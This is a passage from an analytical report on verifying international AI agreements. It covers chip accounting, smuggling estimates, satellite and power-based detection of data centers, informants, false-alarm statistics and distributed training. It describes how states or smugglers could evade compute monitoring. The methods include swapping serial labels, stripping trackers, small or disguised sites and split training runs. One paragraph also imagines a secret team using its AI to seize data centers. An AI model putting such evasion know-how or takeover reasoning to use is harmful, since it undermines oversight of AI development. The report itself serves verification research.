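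Records of installed chips can be false too. The Spectator Australia describes surveillance video from an American smuggling case that shows a defendant using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number tags so that he could swap them. An auditor who read only the labels might confirm that a server was in its rack when it was already in another country. Auditors can guard against this by connecting to a sample of the machines and reading the serial numbers stored in the chips.

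American officials have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments. Five people in the server supply chain told Reuters about the practice, according to BetaNews' *The US sneaks trackers into AI chips to thwart shipments to China*, and buyers in China expect it. Smugglers search the boxes and remove any trackers before forwarding the shipments. If a tracker stops transmitting in a warehouse in Malaysia, investigators still know which warehouse to ask about.

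### The chip balance

To find out whether any chips are missing, analysts subtract what they can account for from what they think the state received:

R = S − X − H − L

Here S is the supply of chips the state has bought or made, X is the number it has re-exported, H is the holdings inspectors have confirmed, L is the number of chips that have failed or been scrapped, and R is the residual. All the figures have to refer to the same date, normally that of the last inspection, because the confirmed holdings start to go out of date after that.

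Suppose a state has exported no chips and the other entries are as follows. The standard error is the typical size of the mistake in an estimate.

| Entry | H100-equivalents | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Confirmed holdings | 1,850,000 | 18,500 |
| Losses | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Residual | 70,000 | about 104,000 |

If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and analysts combine them by adding their squares and taking the root:

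√(100,000² + 18,500² + 20,000²) ≈ 104,000

Seventy thousand H100s would be a very large hidden data center, but analysts cannot tell from these records whether that many chips are missing or none are. If the state had hidden nothing, errors alone would still produce a residual of 70,000 or more about one time in four. The 95 percent range runs from about −133,000 to 273,000, and a negative residual means that the analysts have overcounted somewhere.

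Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty when they balance a plant's uranium or plutonium accounts, as they did in South Africa. They call the discrepancy "material unaccounted for", and it is almost never zero because scales are imperfect and some material sticks to the pipes. Inspectors therefore check whether the discrepancy is too big for measurement error to explain. If they accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and want a 95 percent chance of detecting a real loss, that loss must be about 3.3 times the standard error.

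By that rule, the chip balance above would reliably reveal only a gap of about 340,000 chips or more, which is 17 percent of the supply. Nuclear inspectors face similar limits. A large plant that extracts 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, and measures it to within 1 percent, has a standard error of 80 kilograms. Its books would reliably reveal only a loss of about 260 kilograms or more, and the IAEA counts 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors at such plants therefore also use cameras, seals and frequent visits.

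Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they come in whole units with serial numbers. The supply estimate in the example has an error of 100,000 chips because outsiders usually estimate supply from company revenues, average prices and factory capacity. If the manufacturers and server makers handed over their lists of serial numbers, that error might fall to 10,000. The standard error of the residual would then be about 29,000, and 70,000 missing chips would be hard to attribute to chance. Halving the error in the inspectors' count instead would lower the standard error of the residual only from 104,000 to about 102,000.

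No government is known to have such a list for the whole industry. In 2026 IFP recommended that the US Commerce Department preserve its visibility into American chip sales, and that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power without the other side's help. Compiling the list would probably be more useful per dollar than hunting for secret data centers.

The standard error covers only honest mistakes that are as likely to be too high as too low. Smuggling always makes recorded supply too low. If smugglers brought in 200,000 unrecorded chips, the true residual in the example is 270,000, and the analysts could not tell this from the calculation. They have to estimate smuggling separately and add it to the recorded supply.

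A balance of this kind exists for at least one company, the Singapore cloud provider Megaspeed. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued the equipment across Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Some may have been in transit, in storage or at sites that Nvidia hadn't visited, and nobody has proved that any went to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) includes the case in its estimate of smuggling, but allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

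### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates that smugglers had brought a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and roughly a third of China's. The estimate comes from a simulation that repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain quantity and collects the results. It calculates the total in two ways.

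The diversion estimate begins with indictments and press investigations. The alleged cases on Epoch AI's list total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, mostly from two cases involving Megaspeed and the American server maker Supermicro. US prosecutors accuse several Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment through a front company. They state explicitly only that $510 million worth reached China, though other passages in the indictment suggest that at least half of the total did. The researchers reduce the figures to account for accusations that may be false or overstated, then increase them to account for undiscovered smuggling.

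That scaling depends on the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that comes to light. Suppose the known cases brought 200,000 H100-equivalents to China. The true total is 250,000 if investigators discover 80 percent of smuggling, and 2 million if they discover 10 percent. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This is a reasonable guess, but chip smugglers may be better or worse at hiding than tax evaders, and the result depends more on this number than on any indictment. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the rate is also inconsistent, given as 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 in a note.

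The resale estimate starts with dealers in China, who can legally sell these chips and who advertise for customers. Reporters for The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, which it assumes is between 204 and 12,000 in normal times, with a higher ceiling for part of 2025. It then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use a dealer.

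| Estimate of chips smuggled into China | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 only | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk, 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from diversion | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

ChinaTalk, a newsletter, and Epoch AI both drew on an estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. ChinaTalk's analyst built on that estimate, and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from it, so the CNAS and ChinaTalk figures are not independent support for Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's combined interval is narrower than either of its parts because it averages two sets of simulated results. Averaging improves accuracy only to the extent that the errors are unrelated, and both sets rely on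 some of the same press investigations, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the table suggests.

Even so, the estimate is useful for the balance. Epoch AI's percentages imply that China had bought legally or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Adding the smuggled chips brings the total to between 1.5 million and 2.8 million. A count that left out smuggling would therefore have been too low by at least a fifth, and perhaps by more than half.

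This exercise might be harder to repeat for a state that had stopped cooperating. The resale estimate exists because Chinese dealers talk to customers and sometimes to reporters. A government that wanted to hide its total could tell dealers to stop talking, or buy from the smugglers itself. It would find it much harder to suppress evidence from outside the country, such as front companies in Singapore and servers that never arrived in Malaysia.

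### Chips in other countries' data centers

Analysts also need to know which chips never entered the country, such as those that a Chinese company buys for a subsidiary in Malaysia and uses remotely from Beijing. The number of such chips has probably been growing. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) reported in June that chip orders from Southeast Asia, where many Chinese firms have subsidiaries, had surged over the past year. It couldn't say how many of the chips had gone to those subsidiaries.

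Data-center operators could help fill this gap, since they know which customers use which machines. A government can also demand records from its own companies when they operate abroad. To measure how far American authority reaches in this way, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, searched public sources for data-center projects in 193 countries. They found 775 projects outside the United States, in 123 countries, and recorded who operated each one. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but their share rose to 48 percent when weighted by investment because they tend to run the expensive ones.

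| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% |
| Domestic, in other countries | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign | 12% | Close to zero |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% |

The 48 percent is a minimum within this dataset, because some of the unidentified operators may also be American. Among projects with an identified operator, American companies had about three quarters of the value. Among projects that reportedly involved AI, American companies had 56 percent of the total value, including projects with unidentified operators.

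These shares measure investment, which Richardson and colleagues use as a stand-in for computing capacity because few projects publish their chip counts. The $360 billion in the dataset includes planned data centers that may never open. The researchers stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent building boom, and they warn that China in particular is underreported. The figures are therefore most useful for countries such as the Gulf states, Malaysia or Brazil, and of little use for estimating what is inside China.

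An American operator could confirm, for example, that 30,000 chips sold to a Malaysian customer are still running in Malaysia. Analysts could then stop counting them among the chips that might have gone to China. The operator's local staff also have to obey the host government, which could seize the building or forbid them to send records abroad. A host country outside the dispute has less reason to do either. China has similar laws compelling its companies to hand over data held abroad, so it could check some American customers in the same way, though at far fewer sites.

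### The AI Futures Project's 98.5 percent

Some analysts think governments could trace nearly every chip. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a prediction. Under its "Plan A", the two countries jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move them to data centers that both can audit.

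The project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how in *Introducing Plan A* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Most of the chips are in data centers so large that they use the output of entire power plants. The governments would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

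Public researchers are far from that. In the edition used by a 2026 paper, Epoch AI's tally of chip owners covered 20.2 million chips and identified owners for 15.7 million of them, or 78 percent. Many of the other 4.5 million presumably belong to ordinary companies that don't publish what they buy, and Nvidia's own records would identify many of these owners quickly. But getting from 78 percent to 98.5 percent depends on companies opening their records, and in China this would need the government's consent, which a state that had stopped cooperating would not give.

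If the 98.5 percent is a share of all the chips in the world, it doesn't support Alexander's claim that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips were in audited sites. Epoch AI's percentages imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which China had about 2 million. If 1.5 percent of the world's capacity was missing and all of it was in China, that would be 330,000 H100-equivalents, or about a sixth of China's stock.

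The project's supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China avoids giving it unambiguous evidence of cheating. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the hidden share would be between 200,000 and 2.8 million. In one branch of the story, the secret project has about 500,000. Readers of the supplement cite a median of 1.5 million, which one of the plan's defenders said does not allow for the chance of discovery.

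These quantities are a small share of the world's chips but large in absolute terms. At 40 percent of full speed, 500,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about six days. The project justifies tolerating this by comparison. In a discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan wrote that a secret project would have about 30 times less computing power than the leading companies had before the deal. The defender estimated a roughly 10 percent chance that such a project would develop AI better than top human experts, undetected, before 2040, and a roughly 50 percent chance that the deal would collapse or badly weaken by then.

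Critics have mostly attacked the assumption that a project with few chips must be slow. One commenter pointed out that, by some estimates, a human brain does about as many operations a second as a single H100, so a hidden stock of 1.5 million might be plenty for a team that found a more brain-like design. A defender of the plan replied that people have long been able to look for such designs without success, and that nothing in Plan A makes a breakthrough more likely. The first point is reasonable, but Plan A also requires AI companies to publish their research, which a secret team could read. To limit this risk, the plan would get most of its progress from more chips and hold back new algorithms.

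Another critic thinks a secret project would be more dangerous under Plan A than under a plan to dismantle most chips. Under Plan A, a secret team that built the smartest AI could use it to seize some of the huge legal data centers nearby, so the size of its own chip stock would matter less. The team would gain less from a head start if there were few chips to seize.

Past smuggling gives some evidence of how much compute could be hidden. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute, 3 percent of the world's capacity, is twice the top of the AI Futures Project's range. The comparison is imperfect because smugglers had about two years rather than one, the United States was not enforcing its rules as strictly as Plan A assumes, and many smuggled chips are probably in data centers that inspectors could find. The world's stock has also been growing quickly, and 660,000 H100-equivalents would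 be only 0.3 percent of it by 2029. Still, the comparison suggests that the top of the range should be higher unless enforcement improves a great deal. The project's staff disagreed about the modelling while writing the scenario, and they list it among the subjects that most need further research.

### States with their own fabs

All these methods work best for a state that imports its advanced chips, and China now relies less on legal imports. The newsletter AI Central reports that Chinese customs agents were told to block imports of Nvidia's H200, and that by April 2026 Nvidia had earned nothing from selling the chip in China. China's capacity has therefore been growing mainly through chips it makes, smuggles or rents abroad, and foreign records are poor for all three.

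Published estimates of Chinese production are hard to compare. The investment bank Jefferies expected SMIC, China's leading fab company, to have capacity for nearly 50,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025, according to The National (2025). Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, said that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. The National presents the two figures as contradictory, but they may both be right, because SMIC also makes phone processors and other chips on the same machines. The number of AI chips depends on several quantities that outsiders don't know:

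chips = wafers × share used for AI × dies per wafer × yield × packaging survival / dies per chip

Suppose SMIC processes 600,000 wafers a year, 80 large dies fit on each, every chip needs two dies, and 75 percent survive packaging. If AI chips take 5 percent of the wafers and the yield, the fraction of dies that work, is 20 percent, SMIC makes 180,000 AI chips a year. If they take 20 percent of the wafers and the yield is 50 percent, it makes 1.8 million. Both sets of assumptions are plausible to an outsider, and the totals differ by a factor of ten. According to AI Central, SMIC planned to double its production capacity for 7-nanometer chips, the type used for AI, in 2026.

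Uncertainty like this would make the chip balance much less sensitive. Suppose the state in the earlier example also makes chips at home, and outsiders can estimate its output only with a standard error of 250,000. The standard error of the residual rises from 104,000 to about 271,000, and the balance would reliably detect only gaps of about 890,000 chips or more.

Errors in counting Chinese chips matter somewhat less because the chips are less powerful. The Council on Foreign Relations article *China's AI Chip Deficit* judged in 2025 that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and expected the gap to widen to seventeen times by 2027. At that ratio, an error of 100,000 Huawei chips would matter about as much as an error of 6,000 top American ones. The article argues for keeping export controls, and it relies on the companies' published plans, which Huawei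 may beat or miss. A state can also make up for weak chips by using more of them, though this takes more electricity.

Analysts can check the total against an estimate of how many chips a country would need for the AI it is known to run. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every chip that China has obtained by any route, and a companion article estimates how many the country needs to train and serve its models. If the estimated need were much higher than the count, some chips would be missing from the count. But this check can't find chips that a state keeps idle or uses for secret work, which are the ones inspectors would worry about most.

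Foreign suppliers have some useful records even for a state with fabs, because it has to import some of what the fabs need. High-bandwidth memory has been the tightest limit for China. An Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so with 2 million stacks Huawei could finish at most 250,000 chips, however many dies it had. Huawei stockpiled memory and dies before the controls took effect, as IFP notes in *The H20 Problem*, so a limit based on one year's imports would be too low. The Chinese company CXMT is also developing high-bandwidth memory, and as it succeeds, South Korean sales records will reveal less about Huawei's output.

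The same may eventually happen with the machines that print the dies. The most advanced ones come only from the Dutch company ASML, which knows where it has delivered each one. OODA Loop's *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West* cites a Reuters finding that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, finishing it in early 2025 and then testing it. A prototype is far from a working production line, but a fab equipped only with Chinese-built machines would not appear in ASML's delivery records.

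## Finding and sizing data centers from outside

A state that makes its own AI chips leaves few records abroad, but it still has to house, power and cool the chips. Almost all the electricity they use turns into heat, and other governments can look for that heat and the cooling equipment without the state's permission. They can use what they see to estimate how many chips a known site could hold. They can also use it to search for undeclared sites, though this is much harder.

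### Signs of a data center

Construction is usually the first visible sign of a data center. Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up a frame and close the roof, then install the power and cooling equipment. At the large American sites covered in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), reaching 1 gigawatt of capacity takes 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction, partly based on projections. Anyone who photographs the area every few months should notice a site that big long before it opens. Converting an existing building gives less warning. In 2024, xAI put 100,000 chips into a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee, in about four months.

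A finished data center has several outward signs, and most have innocent explanations too.

| Sign | What an outsider may see | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment | Rows of boxes or towers with fans on top | Factories, hospitals, large offices |
| Backup generators | Identical long boxes in a row along the building | Hospitals, other sites that can't risk a power cut |
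| Power lines | A yard of transformers, or in China often a building with cables leading in | Neighbouring factories |
| Heat | A roof that stays at nearly the same temperature day and night | Any plant that never stops |
| Staff | Parked cars, job advertisements, researchers who stop publishing | Ordinary growth, secret work of another kind |
| Purchases | Orders for chillers, transformers and servers | Ordinary data centers |

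Warehouses also have big flat roofs, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the combination of cooling equipment, generators and a substation to identify data centers. A large building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

Even a clear satellite image may not show what the computers are for. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. Infrared images can at least help show whether a building is in use. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched a satellite that takes thermal images with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, which should be enough to pick out a hot roof or a bank of chillers.

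### From fans to chips

Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity from its cooling equipment, because the operator has to remove about as much heat as the computers produce. Its analysts identify the type of equipment and count the units and fans, ideally in images where each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. They then estimate how much heat each unit can remove from the number and width of its fans and the floor space it takes up. For this they use a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The remaining steps are arithmetic:

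IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

IT power is the power the computing equipment uses. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Peak PUE is the ratio of the whole site's power to the IT power. Epoch AI assumes it is 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. The last two overheads cover the rest of each server and the equipment that connects the servers.

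Suppose an analyst counts 100 chillers that can each remove 1.5 megawatts of heat, and assumes a cooling overhead of 1.15. The IT power is then about 130 megawatts. An H100 with its share of the server and network uses about 1.45 kilowatts, so the site could hold

130,000 / 1.45 ≈ 90,000 H100s

The true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, so the site might hold from 45,000 to 180,000 chips. Epoch AI considers errors that large unusual and estimates that 80 percent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4, which here would mean 64,000 to 126,000 chips.

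The type of chip adds another uncertainty. If Epoch AI doesn't know which chips are in a building, it assumes the owner installed whatever it had acquired about three months earlier. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* put one Nebraska site at 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents. It projects 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028. Power would rise by two thirds and computing capacity by a factor of 4.5, mainly because newer chips do more work per watt. An analyst who knew the site's power exactly but not the age of its chips could misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of nearly three.

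This matters for sites that inspectors counted before being expelled. The operator could replace old chips with new ones in the same hall, and satellite images might show only a few lorries. For a Chinese data center, analysts could instead overestimate capacity if they assumed Nvidia chips, because Huawei's chips do less work per watt.

### Checks against known sites

Researchers have compared some of these estimates with other evidence, nearly always at sites whose owners were not hiding them.

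| Site | Estimate from images | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Omaha (one building) | 210.5 MW of cooling | About 212 MW, from the water flow stated in a permit |
| xAI Colossus, Memphis | 200–500 MW | 300 MW, from published plans |
| Third substation at Colossus | About 150 MW | An extra 150 MW, from the local utility |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | 1.5 GW | Far too high for a building of that size |

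In the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exactly right. Its other estimates were 77 to 118 percent of a reference figure, such as one derived from a known number of chips. But Epoch AI adjusted its model to fit this reference data after larger initial errors, so the agreement is weak evidence of how accurate the model would be at new sites. The Colossus estimate is also a weak test, because its range is so wide that the true value was likely to fall within it.

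At Fairwater, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. They noticed the mistake because the result was absurd, but a smaller error of the same kind could go unnoticed. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover the standard Amazon data center, which has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips.

The Federation of American Scientists examined one site under construction and one in operation. The first was a 100-megawatt data center at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the images showed the site's progress more accurately than the press release did.

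The second was Colossus, where photographs taken from an aeroplane in spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI had sought permits for 15. The company removed some after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Images are well suited to checking a declared number of large outdoor objects, which analysts can count. The study is not fully independent of Epoch AI because its author had helped annotate Epoch AI's images.

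Both groups started from places they already had some reason to examine. Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news, permits, social media and images. Its analysts read which Mississippi county an Amazon site was in, searched the county for freshly cleared land and identified the site by comparing its buildings with those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Epoch AI's database covered 13 American sites and about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025. By 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79. Most of the sites are still in the United States, where local governments publish permits. A secretive state would publish much less, and the Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch.

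### How small a site can get

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small a data center must be for each method to miss it. They consider four sizes, at first assuming that nobody is trying to hide the data center.

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Continuous power | What shows outside | Prospects of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large cooling and power equipment | Good |
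| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant beside a fairly small building | Mostly good, chiefly by satellite |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Poor |
| 100 | About 100 kW | A 12-metre container with a few ordinary air-conditioning units | Very poor without inside information |

A site with 10,000 chips might cover only 2,000 square metres, but it stands out because it needs so much cooling for its size. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. A site with 1,000 chips stands out less because it can use air-cooled chillers, which many ordinary buildings also have. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from better angles, but the pictures still show only the outside.

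Electricity records have the same problem. Data centers, unlike most offices and shops, use power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. At 100 kilowatts, a data center's electricity use is no different from that of many businesses with large refrigerators.

The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single open study, Joshua Clymer's 2025 test of his computer program for recognising data centers in satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the number comes from one analysis and that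 intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Even so, the limit is a serious problem for some proposed agreements. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require states to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and the 10,000 limit is more than 600 times that. Satellites would be far more useful for an agreement that covered only sites with 100,000 chips or more.

A state could make detection harder by disguising the building, its heat or its power supply, but this would cost money and involve more people who might talk. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They describe this range as very uncertain. The number of untraced chips gives only a loose upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

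Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, are more hopeful about infrared images, because heat is hard to mask even when the building is hidden. Neither paper reports a trial in which one team hid a data center and another looked for it. Wasil and colleagues recommend similar exercises, starting on paper. Until someone runs them, governments should treat estimates of how well concealment works as informed guesses.

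### Methods and the consent they need

After a state stops cooperating, the methods that need its consent fail one by one. The table uses the four grades of non-cooperation defined at the start: unanswered questions, refused visits, disabled monitoring and withdrawal. None of the methods depends on the state answering questions, so all of them still work at the first grade.

| Method | Consent it needs | When outsiders lose it |
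|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, visible and infrared | None | Never, though the state may hide more |
| Aircraft and drones | The state's, for its airspace | Usually with refused visits |
| Sensors for vibration and noise near a site | The state's, unless agents place them secretly | Refused visits for new sensors, disabled monitoring for old ones |
| Electricity meter data | The utility's | Disabled monitoring |
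| Interviews at the workplace | The state's | Refused visits |
| Foreign suppliers' records | The suppliers' or their governments' | Never, but they cover only foreign goods |
| Defectors and secret informants | None from the state | Never, if they can get a message out |
| Signals intelligence | None | Never, but the state can change how it communicates |

Overflights have already failed because states stopped cooperating. Under the Open Skies Treaty, the United States, Russia and more than 30 other countries could fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to take photographs. The United States left in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021, and the flights over both countries ended, though their satellites kept taking pictures.

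It is less clear whether outsiders could get meter data. Wasil and colleagues list energy monitoring among the methods a state can use alone, but in a country that refuses access, this means getting grid data by spying. Koopmanschap and Barten treat it as data the utility has to hand over. A utility is unlikely to give foreigners that data against the wishes of a government that controls the grid. Outsiders would still have the readings from before the cut-off, which could show where a large new load had appeared.

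Ground sensors are better at confirming a suspected data center than at searching a country for one. They can pick up vibrations from fans and compressors, even in underground facilities that cameras can't see, but someone has to place them near the right building first.

Baker and colleagues point out that data centers contain many specialised components besides chips, so public statements and confidential documents from the companies that make them could reveal hidden sites. For example, if a foreign manufacturer delivers 80 industrial chillers to a town with no known data center, analysts have good reason to check the town by satellite. This doesn't work if the state buys its chillers domestically, because no foreign supplier has a record of the sale.

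### Informants, defectors and intercepts

People have often revealed what satellites couldn't. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) lists four clandestine nuclear efforts that came to light after 1991:

- Iraq had been enriching uranium with large electromagnets since the 1980s. Inspectors uncovered the project only after the 1991 Gulf War, with help from a defector.
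- An Iranian opposition group in exile revealed two secret nuclear sites in Iran in August 2002.
- Syria built a reactor inside a plain, box-shaped building near the Euphrates. American analysts had seen the building in satellite images, but they became confident about its purpose only in 2007, when they obtained photographs from inside.
- North Korea restarted its programme after the freeze of 1994 to 2002.

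North Korea itself announced the restart of its reactor, so that case shows little about intelligence. In the other three, information from people or from inside the site was decisive or at least very important. But the list includes only discovered programmes, and we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many others stayed hidden. Iraq's project also went unnoticed for most of a decade, far longer than an AI chip stays competitive.

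Intelligence can also lead governments to believe in weapons that don't exist. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes searching for secret AI projects with methods like those once used against secret weapons programmes, and cites the Butler Review, a British official inquiry of 2004. That inquiry also examined why British intelligence had been wrong about Iraq before the 2003 invasion, and found that later checks had cast doubt on a large share of the human sources. Signals intelligence was also used publicly to support the case that Iraq had hidden weapons. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, played recordings of Iraqi officers to the UN Security Council as evidence, but investigators found no stockpiles after the war.

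A secret AI project may be harder to find than a weapons programme. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that chips and data centers are the only ingredients with much of a physical presence, and that research needs relatively few chips. It therefore suggests also watching for unusual hiring and chip rentals, and interviewing researchers and people close to them. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission and correctly concluded that the work had become secret. A government that hid its best AI researchers might give itself away the same way, although AI companies already keep much of their work private for commercial reasons.

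Rewards encourage people to come forward, at least where the law protects them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their reports. Three people shared $83 million for reporting that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The US Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal exports of AI chips. It could help expose smuggling through third countries, but an engineer at a secret Chinese or Russian site would risk prison or worse, and might have no safe way to collect the money. Vladimir Pasechnik had to defect before he could tell Britain about the Soviet biological weapons programme.

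Signals intelligence may reveal little about the training itself. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the heaviest traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the building, and that the operator can cut or disguise the traffic that leaves it. Agencies probably have a better chance of intercepting communications among the people involved, who have to order equipment, arrange payments and report to ministers. How often this works is mostly secret.

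### Two hundred false alarms

Suppose analysts have to find one secret AI site among 20,000 candidates. The number is realistic, because an estimate Koopmanschap and Barten cite puts the world's data centers above 100 kilowatts at 10,000 to 30,000. The analysts have a test that flags a secret site 90 percent of the time and an innocent one only 1 percent of the time. They should expect about

20,000 × 0.01 = 200

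innocent sites on their list, and probably the secret one too. A flagged site then has a chance of only about 1 in 220 of being the one they want, even though the test sounds very accurate.

A long list of suspect sites would be a nuisance while inspectors were in the country. Baker and colleagues envisage using satellites and public information to pick out suspect sites, which inspectors then visit. Scher and colleagues allow for 20 inspections a year, so 200 visits would take ten years, but inspectors could start with the most suspicious sites. Once the state refuses visits, nobody can clear any of the sites on the ground. Innocent sites may stay on the list for years, and their owners can do little to get them removed.

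A government that acts on such a list may also hit the wrong target. In August 1998 the United States destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan with cruise missiles, partly because a soil sample had apparently contained an ingredient of nerve gas. The US government never published convincing evidence that the factory made chemical weapons.

Analysts can shorten the list by running more tests, provided the tests' errors are independent. In the table, each test is assumed to be as accurate as the first.

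| Rule for keeping a site on the list | Innocent sites left | Chance of keeping the secret site | Chance that a listed site is the secret one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by one test | 200 | 90% | 0.4% |
| Flagged by two tests out of two | 2 | 81% | 29% |
| Flagged by three tests out of three | 0.02 | 73% | 97% |
| Flagged by at least two tests out of three | 6 | 97% | 14% |

Requiring all three tests to agree almost eliminates false alarms, but it gives the state a better than one-in-four chance of hiding its secret site. If analysts instead investigate every site that at least two tests flag, they will have to check about six innocent sites but will very probably include the secret one. The two-test rule seems better for deciding where to look harder, but analysts would want all three tests to agree before making a public accusation.

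Real tests are seldom fully independent. A cryptocurrency mine has big fans and uses power steadily, so it can look like an AI data center in both satellite images and electricity records. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two as separate sources, but they are separate only in how analysts collect them. If 150 of the 200 flagged sites are mines and ordinary data centers, the electricity test leaves about 150 on the list instead of 2. A different kind of evidence would help more, such as a record of AI servers delivered to the site or an informant who worked there.

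The number of sites to search also matters. The same estimate puts the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325, though it probably misses some in China. A search with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would wrongly flag only 3 to 13 of them, few enough for a good intelligence service to study each one closely. An agreement that covers smaller sites adds candidates and makes the real sites harder to see.

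### Training spread over many small sites

A developer may not need a large site. It can divide a training run among many small ones, where each group of chips trains its own copy of the model and the sites occasionally combine their results over the internet. Rahman (2026) modelled this in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where several of the people who wrote Scher and colleagues' draft agreement also work. He concludes that a well-funded developer could exceed existing and proposed limits on training by using sites too small for those limits to cover. This would take more chips than using one large data center because it is less efficient.

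Rahman's conclusion depends on extrapolation. The largest published run of the kind he models used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about half the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. His main formulas are based on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and he extends them to as many as 250 times that number. He considers the general finding robust but the exact figures uncertain for runs above 10²⁶ operations.

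He also rates the countermeasures. In the table, the last column adds what each would need from the country where the training takes place.

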